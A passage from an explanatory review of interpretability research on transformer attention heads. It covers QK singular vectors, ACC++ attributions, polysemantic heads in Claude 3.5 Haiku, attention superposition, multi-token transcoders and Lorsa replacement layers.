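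They also prove that, for a single pair, the singular vectors line up exactly with the two features if all the features together spread evenly in every direction. If the spread is uneven, the singular vectors can tilt away from the two features, which reduces their response to other features that overlap with the pair. In a test with about as much unevenness as in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. This is far from random, but a similarity of 0.75 still means an angle of 41 degrees.

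The toy model also avoids the difficult case of equal singular values, because its 20 pairs have different target scores. When two singular values are equal, their singular vectors are not unique, because rotating the two query directions and the two key directions in the same way gives the same matrix. An induction head that matches thousands of different tokens about equally strongly could have many nearly equal singular values, and its singular vectors would then be arbitrary mixtures of features.

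Franco, Loughridge and Crovella did not know the true features of real models, so they tested the alignment indirectly. If a head attends because of a few features, a few singular vectors should account for its relative attention. They followed heads from the names task through the training of Pythia-160M. By the end, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for a head's relative attention.

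Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values the same made this concentration disappear. The largest contributions also often came from directions with small singular values, so the result doesn't just come from a few dominant directions in W_QK. This is good evidence that the head's own directions are special in some way, though it doesn't establish that each one is a feature.

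The count of one to four is probably too low, because it is the size of the smallest set of terms whose sum reaches the total, which ignores negative terms. If the terms were 5, 4, −3 and −3, the total would be 3 and the first term alone would reach it, although all four matter. The count also applies to one pair of tokens at a time, so it doesn't contradict Lee's figure of about 20 components for a whole text.

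### Splitting up an attention weight

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, stopped using relative attention and split the attention weight itself. Their method, ACC++, starts from what they call signals. A query-side signal is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one of the head's query directions. Key-side signals are defined the same way, using the key directions. Signal r contributes c_rj to the score of position j, so the full score is s_j = Σ_r c_rj.

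To divide up the weight on position j, they use integrated gradients, a general method for explaining a network's output. It multiplies all the scores by a number t and raises t gradually from 0 to 1. At t = 0 every score is zero and each of the n visible positions has a weight of 1/n. At t = 1 the weights are the real ones. At each step, the derivative of softmax shows how much each signal changes the weight, and the method adds up these small changes:

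IG_r = ∫₀¹ A_j(t) (c_rj − Σ_k A_k(t) c_rk) dt

The bracket compares what the signal adds to position j with the attention-weighted average of what it adds across positions. This fixes the weakness of relative attention, which weights every competing position equally.

Adding up the formula over all signals replaces c_rj with s_j and c_rk with s_k. The expression inside the integral is then the rate at which A_j(t) changes as t rises, so

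Σ_r IG_r = A_j(1) − A_j(0) = A_j − 1/n

The attributions therefore account for exactly the difference between the real weight and a uniform one. The derivative at t = 1 alone would not do this. It is close to zero when a weight is close to one, so it would attribute almost nothing to the signals that produced the weight.

For example, suppose the query can see only "Vancouver", "Montreal" and "speaks", and three signals contribute to their scores. One responds to cities, one responds only to "Montreal" and one adds the same amount everywhere. The middle columns give each signal's attribution for the weight on each token:

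| Signal | Added to the three scores | "Vancouver" | "Montreal" | "speaks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 3, 3, 0 | +0.115 | +0.154 | −0.269 |
| "Montreal" only | 0, 1, 0 | −0.183 | +0.234 | −0.051 |
| Same everywhere | 2, 2, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of attributions | 5, 6, 2 | −0.068 | +0.388 | −0.320 |
| Attention weight (sum + 1/3) | | 0.265 | 0.721 | 0.013 |

Attributing the score of "Vancouver" would credit the third signal with 2 and the second signal with nothing. Integrated gradients give the third signal no credit and the second signal the largest effect on "Vancouver", because the second signal draws attention to a competitor. The distractors that Friedman and colleagues found in GPT-2 small work the same way.

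### The starting point and the text

The total for "Vancouver" is always −0.068 if the calculation starts from uniform weights, but its division between the signals depends on the path. Integrated gradients raise all the contributions together. Suppose we added them one at a time instead:

| Method | City signal | "Montreal" signal |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | +0.115 | −0.183 |
| Add the city signal first | +0.155 | −0.222 |
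| Add the "Montreal" signal first | +0.053 | −0.121 |

All three are valid ways to divide the total. Integrated gradients don't require choosing an order, but that doesn't make the resulting shares the true share of each signal.

The choice of starting point can change the sign of the total. Take a head that normally gives 90% of its attention to a sink and divides the rest evenly among 99 other tokens, so each gets about 0.001. If one of them gets 0.005, that is about five times its usual weight. But if the starting point is uniform attention over the 100 tokens, each token starts at 0.01, so the attributions add up to −0.005 and appear to explain why the head avoids that token. For heads with a strong sink, a starting point where the sink already has its usual score would often be more informative.

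The attributions also apply only to the text at hand. If "Montreal" is removed from the example, "Vancouver" gets a weight of 0.953, and the city signal accounts for all the difference from the uniform weight of 0.5. The signal's attribution rises from 0.115 to 0.453, although it still adds 3 to the score of "Vancouver". Unlike entries computed from the parameters, these attributions can't be tabulated for the head and reused on other texts.

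ACC++ depends less on these choices than the attributions do, because it uses them only to rank the signals. It removes the highest-ranked signal, recalculates the softmax and repeats this until the attention weight falls below a threshold. In the names task the threshold is 2.5/n, or 0.125 for a text of 20 tokens. This procedure confirms that removing the final set of signals takes away most of the attention. A smaller set might do the same, because the method never updates its ranking. Franco, Rohr and colleagues chose the threshold from the distribution of attention weights, and say that they have no general rule for setting it.

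### Different circuits for different prompts

To trace a whole circuit, ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the answer. For each attention head among them, it finds the signals that make the head attend where it does, then repeats the process for the heads that wrote those signals. This needs only one run of the model on the prompt and no replacement model. However, tracing stops at any MLP layer it reaches, because ACC++ doesn't trace what made the layer write a signal.

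The circuits are much smaller than those of an earlier version, ACC, which used relative attention:

| Model (names task) | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Accounting for softmax probably explains some of this reduction, but ACC++ also defines signals more narrowly than ACC, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. On this task, removing the signals ACC++ selected changed the model's performance much more than removing random ones. This suggests that the smaller circuits still contain signals that affect the model's answers as well as its attention.

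Because the method traces each prompt separately, Franco, Rohr and colleagues could compare circuits between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the right answer was the first or second name in the sentence. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed a larger number of smaller groups, which mostly followed the wording of the prompt.

In GPT-2, the two groups of circuits differ mainly in the signals their heads receive. The name mover L9H9 takes part in both groups, but the signals entering its queries point in partly opposite directions. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the right answer comes first, this signal can't identify it, and the circuit relies on more general signs of parallel structure. An average over both kinds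 of prompt, like the one used to test the original names circuit, would hide this difference.

The researchers found a similar pattern in mGPT, a multilingual model. Its circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese shared many components but often used different signals. Languages with more similar grammar had more similar circuits (the correlation between grammatical distance and circuit distance was 0.83), though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

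The descriptions of the signals are less reliable than the circuits. A language model wrote them, and another model judged whether they fitted the tokens that activate each signal. A description passed if it fitted these tokens reliably better than random ones, which even a vague description can do. In GPT-2 small, 63% of signals had a description that passed, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The names of the two mechanisms in L9H9 are therefore plausible guesses.

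Rotary encoding adds another complication for Pythia and Gemma. ACC++ applies the rotation to the vectors before they enter W_QK, so that each head keeps one fixed set of singular vectors. The scores remain exact. Moving both tokens one position later leaves the distance between them, and so the score, unchanged, but it can change how the score divides among the singular vectors. The same match between two features could therefore look like a different signal later in the text.

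### QK diagonalization

A learned dictionary could avoid having to start again with every text. In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, described such an attempt at Anthropic, which they call QK diagonalization:

1. One encoder turns a head's queries into features, and another does the same for its keys.
2. Query feature m interacts only with key feature m, so the score is Σ_m a_m(i) b_m(j), where a_m(i) and b_m(j) are the activations of the two features.
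3. A softmax turns these scores into an attention pattern.
4. Training reduces the squared difference between this pattern and the real one, with penalties that keep few features active.

The name comes from the second step. In a table with a row for every query feature and a column for every key feature, only the diagonal would have entries. That is far fewer than the 69 million entries in the table that Wynroe and Sharkey had to start from. The singular vectors of W_QK also pair up one to one, but they give a head only as many pairs as it has dimensions, while a learned dictionary can have thousands of pairs and use a few at a time.

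Jermyn and colleagues looked for a setup in which these rank-1 features matched the real patterns with a normalised error of about 0.25 or less, using far fewer active features than the head has dimensions. They could not find one. The limit on active features matters because a 64-dimensional head's own query and key coordinates already give the exact score as a sum of 64 products, so a dictionary that needs about as many active features is no simpler.

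In almost every version tested, roughly a thousand features, all of them induction features, accounted for nearly all of the attention scores. Many were easy to interpret and more specific than matching identical tokens. Some handled induction on surnames, on syllables in words that start with C or K, or on words for directions. With training on one head, the remaining features were mostly inactive. With training on several heads together, about half of the remaining features added to the scores and half subtracted, so they cancelled out.

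Making the dictionary larger did not help, although it does with ordinary sparse autoencoders. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that rank-1 features are too limited, though their training setup may also be the problem. One reason to agree with them is that an induction head performs the same comparison for every token. A rank-1 feature can check for only one kind of match, such as surnames, so covering every kind takes many features.

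Wynroe and Sharkey's results also suggest that the one-to-one rule may be a cause. They reproduced attention patterns in GPT-2 small well with only 14 to 20 active features in each dictionary, but they let any query feature interact with any key feature. That allows up to 400 interactions between active features, and a diagonal dictionary would need a separate feature for each interaction that mattered. This evidence is only suggestive because the two projects used different measures of error, and Jermyn and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

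They then turned to high-rank features, in which the query and key sides each produce several numbers instead of one, and the feature adds the dot product of the two sets to the score. A single such feature could match any surname with an earlier copy of the same surname. But the feature would itself be a small QK matrix, so researchers would still have to work out what it compares.

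## Is a single head the right unit?

Every OV and QK matrix belongs to one head, so a description built from these matrices inherits any problem with treating the head as the unit. Three things can go wrong:

- A polysemantic head carries out several unrelated behaviours, and its matrices mix them together.
- In attention superposition, several heads share one behaviour, and none of them shows it clearly alone.
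- A high-rank behaviour is a single behaviour that needs many dimensions, which makes it hard to describe even if one head does nothing else.

Finding better units than heads would solve polysemanticity and superposition, but a high-rank behaviour would be just as hard to describe in the new units.

### Heads with several behaviours

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) found heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They searched with the same kind of OV table as the copy-suppression study, and tested heads on tokens from sequences such as numbers, months and letters. A head passed if it gave the next item a higher logit than any other item in the sequence for more than half of these tokens.

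The head in Pythia-1.4B that did best on this test also does other things. Gould and colleagues ran the model on 128 random texts and looked at the predictions that got worse without the head's direct effect. Besides succession, they found that the head completed acronyms, copied earlier tokens and favoured numbers greater than an earlier one. Succession accounted for 38% of the head's reduction in loss, and 29% fitted none of these four behaviours. The OV test correctly detected succession, but it covered only ordered sequences, so it could not have revealed the acronyms.

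Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, judged at least 90% of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small to be polysemantic. For each layer, they trained an SAE on the concatenated outputs of its heads, taken before the multiplication by W_O. Each feature direction therefore has one slice per head, and the norm of a slice shows roughly how much that head contributes to the feature. They based their judgment of each head on the ten features to which it contributed the largest share.

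This estimate depends on what counts as one behaviour. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a different next token, such as "board". These are easy to recognise as one behaviour, but ten features of a more abstract behaviour might look unrelated. The same uncertainty affects *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026), which interprets each of a head's singular vectors separately instead of giving the head a single name.

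### Why a head differs from a neuron

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, while a neuron can't. An MLP neuron always writes in the same direction. If it responds to both French text and closing brackets, later layers receive the same vector in both cases and need other neurons to tell them apart. Superposition means this kind of sharing. (There are odd exceptions. In January 2024, Anthropic described a neuron with three meanings that the model distinguished using the rest of the residual stream, with no help from other neurons.)

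A head can write in many directions. Suppose its OV matrix is

W_OV = w_1 r_1^T + w_2 r_2^T

where w_1 and w_2 are perpendicular. If the head attends to a token that contains r_1 but not r_2, it writes along w_1, and if it attends to a token that contains only r_2, it writes along w_2. A later layer that reads along w_1 picks up the first behaviour and none of the second, without consulting any other head.

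In principle, one could split such a head into two, each with one term of W_OV and its own part of W_QK. But the original head has only one softmax. If a query triggers both behaviours equally strongly, the two keys each get about half the attention, while two separate heads could each give their key nearly all of it. The split therefore works well only if the same query rarely triggers both behaviours. Each new head also needs an attention sink for queries that don't trigger its behaviour.

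### The line-width head

HeadVis is an interactive tool from Anthropic that shows where a head attends across a large sample of ordinary text and splits the head's scores and outputs into features. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, announced a public version covering 37 models and more than 36,000 heads. Luger and colleagues used the tool to study heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

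The easiest case was the head that matches rhyming sounds. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", because a query feature for the vowel sound matches a key feature for a line break after that sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as in an ordinary induction head, so only the QK circuit is unusual.

A second head comes from the earlier work on line breaking, where it helps to measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also does two other things:

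- Haiku's tokenizer splits the years 1000–1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first.
- The tokenizer also splits long words, and the head often attends from a later piece to an earlier one, such as from "ability" to "interpret".

To check whether these behaviours also differ inside the head, Luger and colleagues took the pairs of tokens for which its output was largest. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to the queries, keys and outputs. The behaviours formed separate clusters in all three. They treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses, not proof, because vectors can differ in directions that don't affect the attention score. But together with the attention patterns, the clusters are strong evidence that the head is polysemantic. They don't know whether the head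 is also in superposition with other heads.

Of the two seemingly simple new behaviours, the one involving years has an unexpected cutoff. When Luger and colleagues put every year into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the QK attributions had revealed this limit. A rule covering all years from 1000 to 1999 would be correct for 987 of the 1,000 years, so average accuracy alone would barely show the mistake.

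### One behaviour or many?

The answer-selection head, which Kamath and colleagues studied on multiple-choice questions, is harder to classify. None of the texts that activate it most are multiple-choice questions, and its queries, keys and outputs form one continuous cloud instead of separate clusters.

QK attributions suggest that the head follows a common pattern across tasks. In a multiple-choice question, a query feature indicating that the model is about to answer matches a key feature for the correct answer. The head does something similar when the model classifies sentiment or continues a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the key features mark some content as relevant, the query features indicate that the model is about to produce such content, and the OV circuit copies that content.

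However, each of these cases involves different features. To find out whether the head treats them as the same, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by W_K and looked for other features that ended up nearby. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, even though these were almost perpendicular to the "correct answer" feature in the residual stream. For the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a year feature were all about years.

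Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general behaviour, identifying what the model is about to mention again. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on every text. One useful test would be to add a sentiment key feature to a multiple-choice question. If the head has one general behaviour, the query should attend to that feature too.

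If their guess is right, it also weakens the estimate that 90% of GPT-2 small's heads are polysemantic. Someone who inspected this head's features one by one could easily conclude that it has a separate behaviour for each type of text.

### Attending to the odd one out

The last head mostly attends between places, people and teams, but in unexpected ways. It attends from "Madrid" to Messi and not to Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. In a list of countries, it attends from "Europe" to Zambia, the only country listed that is outside Europe.

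Luger and colleagues tested this on 185 sentences that each list five cities and say all five are in one country, when only four are. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the city outside the country than to any of the other four. For a head whose attention did not depend on which country a city is in, the figure would be about 20%.

To look for the cause, Luger and colleagues computed a query for each country and a key for each city, then subtracted the average query from the queries and the average key from the keys. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so W_Q and W_K reverse the sign. They call this same-set suppression.

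The head can favour foreign cities without recognising them, because softmax raises their weights when the scores of domestic cities fall. Suppose the match lowers the scores of four domestic cities to −2 and leaves the foreign one at 0. If the head can attend only to these five cities, the foreign one gets a weight of 0.65 and each of the others gets 0.09. The foreign city's score alone doesn't explain the attention it receives.

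On ordinary text, the behaviour is much harder to recognise. Some of the examples that activate the head contain no places, and others contain only places from one region. In one example about a trip to Zambia, the head attends from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The largest positive contribution to this attention score comes from an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambia feature at the key.

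An earlier head had attended from the word "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambia features at the position of "a", which is otherwise unrelated to Zambia. This is K-composition, as in an induction head. Looking only at which tokens attend to each other could not have revealed the connection.

Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08, which fits same-set suppression. With the 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so something else about Ivory Coast must matter. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated one part of what this head does with places.

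They also acknowledge a more general limit. They have studied only one query and one key at a time, so they would miss any rule that depends on competition between keys, including priority rules such as attending to A if it is present and otherwise to B. They would like to know how often heads use priority rules.

### A toy model that turned out to be simpler

Attention superposition is the idea that a layer might carry out more attention behaviours than it has heads, just as a network can represent more features than it has dimensions.

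Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) describes an experiment on one-layer models trained to reproduce conflicting skip-trigrams. For example, if token 0 appears earlier, token 1 should be followed by token 4, and token 2 by token 5. These conflict like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", so a single head would mix them up. When there were more conflicting skip-trigrams than heads, the model spread each one over at least two heads.

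Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how a model with only two heads can solve this task perfectly:

1. The first head attends from the current token to itself and raises the logit of the token that would complete the skip-trigram. After 1, it always promotes 4.
2. The second head attends to 0 if it is present, and writes nothing. Otherwise it attends to the current token and cancels what the first head wrote.

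The second head attends to 0 when it is present and to the current token otherwise. If each head writes an effect of size 5, the logit of 4 after 1 rises by 5 when 0 is present and by 5 − 5 = 0 when it isn't. Two heads are enough for a large number of skip-trigrams, so the team was no longer certain that the example counted as superposition. The example still shows that studying a single head can mislead, because anyone who looked only at the first would conclude that the model always promotes 4 after 1. In practice, trained models divide the skip-trigrams between the two heads, so neither has such a clear role.

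*An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, a follow-up by other researchers, drew a similar objection. One of the researchers later agreed that a simpler solution existed, although the model tended to learn the more complicated one. In retrospect, that researcher was much less impressed by the work.

### Five behaviours in two heads

In January 2024, Anthropic described a toy model that resembles feature superposition more closely. It starts with five "attentional features", each with its own attention pattern P_m and OV matrix M_m. The correct output is what five separate heads would write, followed by a function that sets negative numbers to zero. The model has to imitate this with two heads. It learns five two-dimensional vectors b_m, which determine how much of each pattern and each OV matrix goes into each head. Multiplying out the two heads gives

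output at i = Σ_m Σ_n (b_m · b_n) Σ_j P_m,ij M_n x_j

before negative numbers become zero. The terms with m = n are the five correct behaviours. In every other term, the model moves information along one feature's attention pattern but transforms it with another feature's OV matrix. To remove these errors, the five vectors would all have to be perpendicular, which is impossible in two dimensions. If they were spread evenly around a circle, for instance, neighbouring vectors would have a dot product of 0.31.

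The errors matter little if they rarely coincide with anything important, so the experiment used sparse attention patterns and OV matrices, in which most entries were zero. The learned vectors formed a regular geometric arrangement like those in earlier work on feature superposition. When the OV matrices were dense, signs of superposition mostly disappeared.

This model's main weakness is that it receives the attention patterns ready-made and can mix them freely, even with negative coefficients. A real head has to produce its pattern with a softmax, so its weights can't be negative and must sum to one. Luger and colleagues, some of whom worked on the toy model, say it is unclear whether such models capture something that happens in real heads.

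*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) partly answers this objection with a small softmax attention model that solves several regression tasks at once. With enough heads, each task gets its own pair of heads, one with a positive effect and one with a negative effect. With only three heads for two tasks, one head has a negative effect on the first task and a positive effect on the second. A softmax head can therefore work on more than one task when there are too few heads for each task to have its own pair, at least in a problem much simpler than language.

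### Is there superposition in language models?

Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours are spread across several heads, but they know of no confirmed example in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but becomes clear when a few heads are studied together. The line-breaking heads don't qualify, because each can be interpreted alone.

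Seemingly redundant heads are one place to look for attention superposition. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), which began as a search for it, raises the question of why models have several induction heads or name movers, but leaves finding a clear example of superposition to future work. According to Kissane and colleagues, some induction heads in GPT-2 small respond mainly to long repeated passages and others to short ones, so heads that look redundant may have different jobs.

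*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) provides more direct evidence from a small model, though the paper calls it preliminary. On average, heads in the model's second layer gave the correct token only about 80% of their attention. Making one head's attention more concentrated while the others stayed active often made the model worse, so the imperfect attention seems to be useful in combination with the other heads.

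Other evidence comes from replacing heads with learned units. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that about a quarter of its learned units are spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues found that when each feature in a learned replacement layer could use only one head, the layer needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. These results make superposition more plausible, but a learned unit that spans several heads might not be a unit of the original model.

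Bushnaq and colleagues reserve the term "superposition" for layers that spread more computations over a set of heads than there are heads in the set. Their parameter subcomponents usually span several heads, but that alone does not meet this strict definition. For example, if four heads together only attend to the previous token, the behaviour is distributed but not in superposition.

### Behaviours that need many dimensions

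Even a head with a single behaviour can be hard to describe. A copying head needs many OV dimensions to copy many different tokens, and splitting it into one-dimensional features produces hundreds of small rules, such as the one for "board". Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of one-dimensional heads can't approximate every real head well. They hope that most attentional features need only two to six dimensions, which researchers have some experience interpreting. However, some features may need nearly all of a head's dimensions.

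There may be no clear boundary between simple and high-rank behaviours. When Jermyn and colleagues grouped learned attention features by the heads that carry them, the group sizes formed a continuous range. They had expected many small groups for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for induction.

A behaviour with many dimensions, such as succession, can still have a short description if the dimensions share a structure. Gould and colleagues found ten features in the successor head's input, one for each final digit of an item's position in its sequence. The feature for 2 is present in "2", "32", "February" and "second", and the head uses it to promote items whose position ends in 3. To test this, they subtracted the feature for 5 from "fifth" and added the one for 7, and the head then promoted "eighth".

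Such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20–29 and 53% for months when the new digit was larger than the old one. They mostly failed when it was smaller, because the head also has a general bias toward larger numbers that the ten features don't explain. They also failed for days and letters. The ten features therefore simplify this behaviour without fully accounting for it.

Nobody has found a comparable structure for the answer-selection head. An automatic search would face two difficulties that Lee and colleagues raise about splitting QK matrices without choosing the properties in advance. The parts may have different numbers of dimensions, and several may direct attention to the same token, so the attention pattern alone would not show what each part does.

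## Can a learned layer stand in for attention?

If heads are the wrong units, researchers might find better ones by training a new layer of thousands of small units to reproduce an attention layer's output. They can then study those units instead of the heads. Transcoders already replace MLP layers in this way. Attention is harder because each unit needs an attention pattern as well as an output direction. The methods so far differ mainly in where that pattern comes from, which also determines what they leave unexplained.

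### Features of the attention output

The attention-output SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained in 2024, the earliest of these methods, act only after the heads have attended and don't model attention itself. Tracing their features back to key positions relies on the attention pattern the model computed, so it can't explain that pattern.

Jermyn and colleagues also trained such SAEs and added them to attribution graphs. The graphs could then place each attention step in a particular layer and position, instead of adding up every path between two features. This helped less than they expected, because the new features were often similar to those already in the graph or easy to guess from them. Another drawback is that a feature may come mostly from one head on one prompt and from a different head on the next.

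### Multi-token transcoders

Jermyn and colleagues preferred a method they call the multi-token transcoder. It learns what information to move and which heads should move it, in three parts:

1. An encoder turns the residual stream vector at each position j into feature activations f_m(x_j), as in an SAE.
2. Each feature m has a head-loading vector, a list of learned coefficients ℓ_mh with one entry for each head in the layer. These mix the heads' attention patterns into one pattern for the feature. An extra coefficient, ℓ_m0, lets the feature stay where it is.
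3. A decoder writes the feature's direction d_m at the query position.

Together these give

output at i = Σ_m d_m Σ_j P^m_ij f_m(x_j), where P^m_ij = Σ_h ℓ_mh A^h_ij + ℓ_m0 1[i = j]

For example, suppose one head gives "Sally" a weight of 0.6 and another gives it 0.3. A feature with loadings of 0.5 and 1 for these heads moves 0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.3 = 0.6 of its activation from "Sally" to the query position. These loadings are the same on every text, unlike the head loadings that Kamath and colleagues compute for each edge of a graph.

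The team trained transcoders with 100,000 features each on single layers of an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns. One attends to surprising items, such as the few 2s in a long list of 1s. Another tracks negative sentiment that is about to be negated, writing a positive value before the reversal and a negative one after it. Many others read from the current token and subtract what they read at the previous token, which they can do because coefficients can be negative. The team doesn't know what these features are for, but suggests they may detect changes between consecutive tokens.

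The head-loading vectors also group features in sensible ways. Induction features rely mainly on known induction heads, and several of these features often have nearly identical loadings. Other groups track the current position in a sentence or help predict delimiters.

Some features don't move information between token positions. They were common when the transcoder had to predict the residual stream after the whole layer, including its MLP, and much rarer when it had to predict only the attention output. This makes sense if these features reproduce the MLP's computation. A few remained in the second case, so attention heads seem to do some purely local computation too.

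### Evidence from the transcoders

The single-head version of the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse, more often attending between tokens that seemed unrelated. Jermyn and colleagues count this as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

Part of the gap may come from behaviours that are spread across several heads without being in superposition. If four heads do the same thing, a transcoder that mixes heads can describe them with one feature, while a single-head version may need four. The single-head version also can't subtract one head's pattern from another's.

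The team next asked whether the information a feature carries is linked to where the heads move it. They trained an encoder purely as an SAE, so it chose features without regard to attention, and trained a separate decoder to move each feature through one head. This model did somewhat better than an ordinary single-head transcoder when very few features were active and the error was high. Otherwise it was about equal or substantially worse, and its features often attended too broadly or mixed several behaviours.

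A second comparison was less clear, since transcoder features looked only somewhat cleaner than SAE features sent through whichever head moved them most. Together, the results suggest that a model often uses particular information with a particular attention pattern. The OV and QK matrices are algebraically separate, but someone who looks for features in each alone may miss this link.

The evidence that behaviours span layers comes from another kind of SAE, trained on the value vectors of all the heads in a layer. Jermyn and colleagues chose layers 4 and 10, which contain the clearest induction heads, and compared one SAE for both layers with a separate SAE for each layer. The joint SAE reached the same error with about half as many active features, or an error about 0.3 lower with the same number.

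The size of this advantage is uncertain. The team says it combined the errors of the two separate SAEs by adding them and dividing by √2. Taken literally, this would give two SAEs with errors of 0.3 each a combined error of 0.42, rather than their average of 0.3. The description may just be loosely worded. Even with a fair measure, shared features wouldn't necessarily mean that one behaviour spans both layers, because value vectors come from the residual stream, which carries much of the same information at layers 4 and 10.

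Multi-token transcoders can't explain why a head attended where it did, because they reuse the model's attention patterns. Jermyn and colleagues hoped to explain this with QK diagonalization. They had also tried a more ambitious method that would learn new attention patterns from scratch.

### A penalty for complicated heads

That method, the attention replacement layer, is an attention layer with many more heads than the original, trained to produce the same output from the same input. Each new head is meant to carry out one behaviour. Since a head could still mix several, the team penalised complicated heads, using the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values) to measure how complicated a matrix is:

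penalty = (‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖)^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

Here ‖·‖ is the nuclear norm, and the penalties of all the heads add up. To see why β has to lie in this range, suppose that β is 3/4 and every nonzero singular value is 1:

| Behaviour | How the heads divide it | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Four unrelated skip-trigrams | One head with rank-4 QK and OV matrices | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 |
| Four unrelated skip-trigrams | Four heads with rank-1 matrices | 4 × (1 × 1)^0.75 = 4 |
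| Induction with four matching and four copying dimensions | One head with rank-4 QK and OV matrices | (4 × 4)^0.75 = 8 |
| Induction with four matching and four copying dimensions | Four heads, each with the whole QK matrix and one OV dimension | 4 × (4 × 1)^0.75 = 11.3 |

The penalty is lower with separate heads for the skip-trigrams and a single head for induction. Merging the skip-trigram heads would lower the penalty if β were below 1/2, and splitting the induction head would lower it if β were above 1. Computing a nuclear norm takes a lot of compute, but penalising the squared sizes of W_Q and W_K gives the same solutions as penalising the nuclear norm of their product.

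The layer learned some heads for specific skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. It was hard to scale to large numbers of heads, and the team had many possible training losses but no clear measure for comparing them. They set the method aside, although they still think it could probably work. Its failure is stronger evidence that such a layer is hard to train than that attention lacks units of this kind.

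### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University got further with a more restricted design. *Low-Rank Sparse Attention*, or Lorsa, is the replacement layer introduced in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Each of its units reads one direction w_v and writes one direction w_o, so its OV matrix has rank one. Its activation at query position i is

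z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v^T x_j)

where A is a pattern that the unit computes with its own queries and keys. At each position, the layer keeps only the units with the largest activations and adds up their outputs, z_i w_o. The terms of the sum show how much each earlier token contributed, which the team calls the unit's z pattern.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the original layer | 12 | 32 |
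| Lorsa units in the replacement | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits in the replacement | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa units active at each token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters in the original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters in the replacement | 18 million | 512 million |

The team also wanted one-dimensional QK circuits, but the error rose sharply when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. Giving each of the thousands of units its own full-sized QK circuit would take too many parameters, so groups of 64 units share one in Pythia and groups of 128 in Llama. The team concedes that such a group is almost an ordinary head, except that its output dimensions can switch on and off separately. A Pythia layer with Lorsa has eight times as many QK circuits as the original layer, each as large as an original one.

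Lorsa recovered familiar behaviours in Pythia-160M, including units for acronyms, succession, copy suppression and attention sinks. One induction unit handles only the word "you". It attends to earlier places where "you" followed the current token, often "with", "thank" or "do". Two of Pythia's heads contribute almost equally to this unit, so someone studying either head alone would see only about half of it.

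The clearest result is about arithmetic in Llama. For "36+62=", six units bring information about the two numbers to the end of the prompt:

| Number | First unit responds to | Second unit responds to | Third unit responds to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 27 to 43 | Last digit 4, 5 or 6 | Last digit 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | 38 to 63 | 55 to 99 | Last digit 2 |

No single unit identifies a number, but only 36 fits the whole first row and only 62 fits the whole second row. These descriptions come from running the units on a 100 × 100 grid of possible sums, so they are much more specific than labels based on a few examples.

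In a broader test, GPT-4o wrote descriptions of Lorsa units and SAE features in Pythia and used them to predict the units' and features' activations and token contributions. In 24 comparisons between layers, Lorsa scored reliably higher than the SAEs in six, lower in three and about the same in 15. Both methods did worse in later layers. Lorsa units are therefore about as easy to describe as SAE features, but the test doesn't show whether the units match how the model works.

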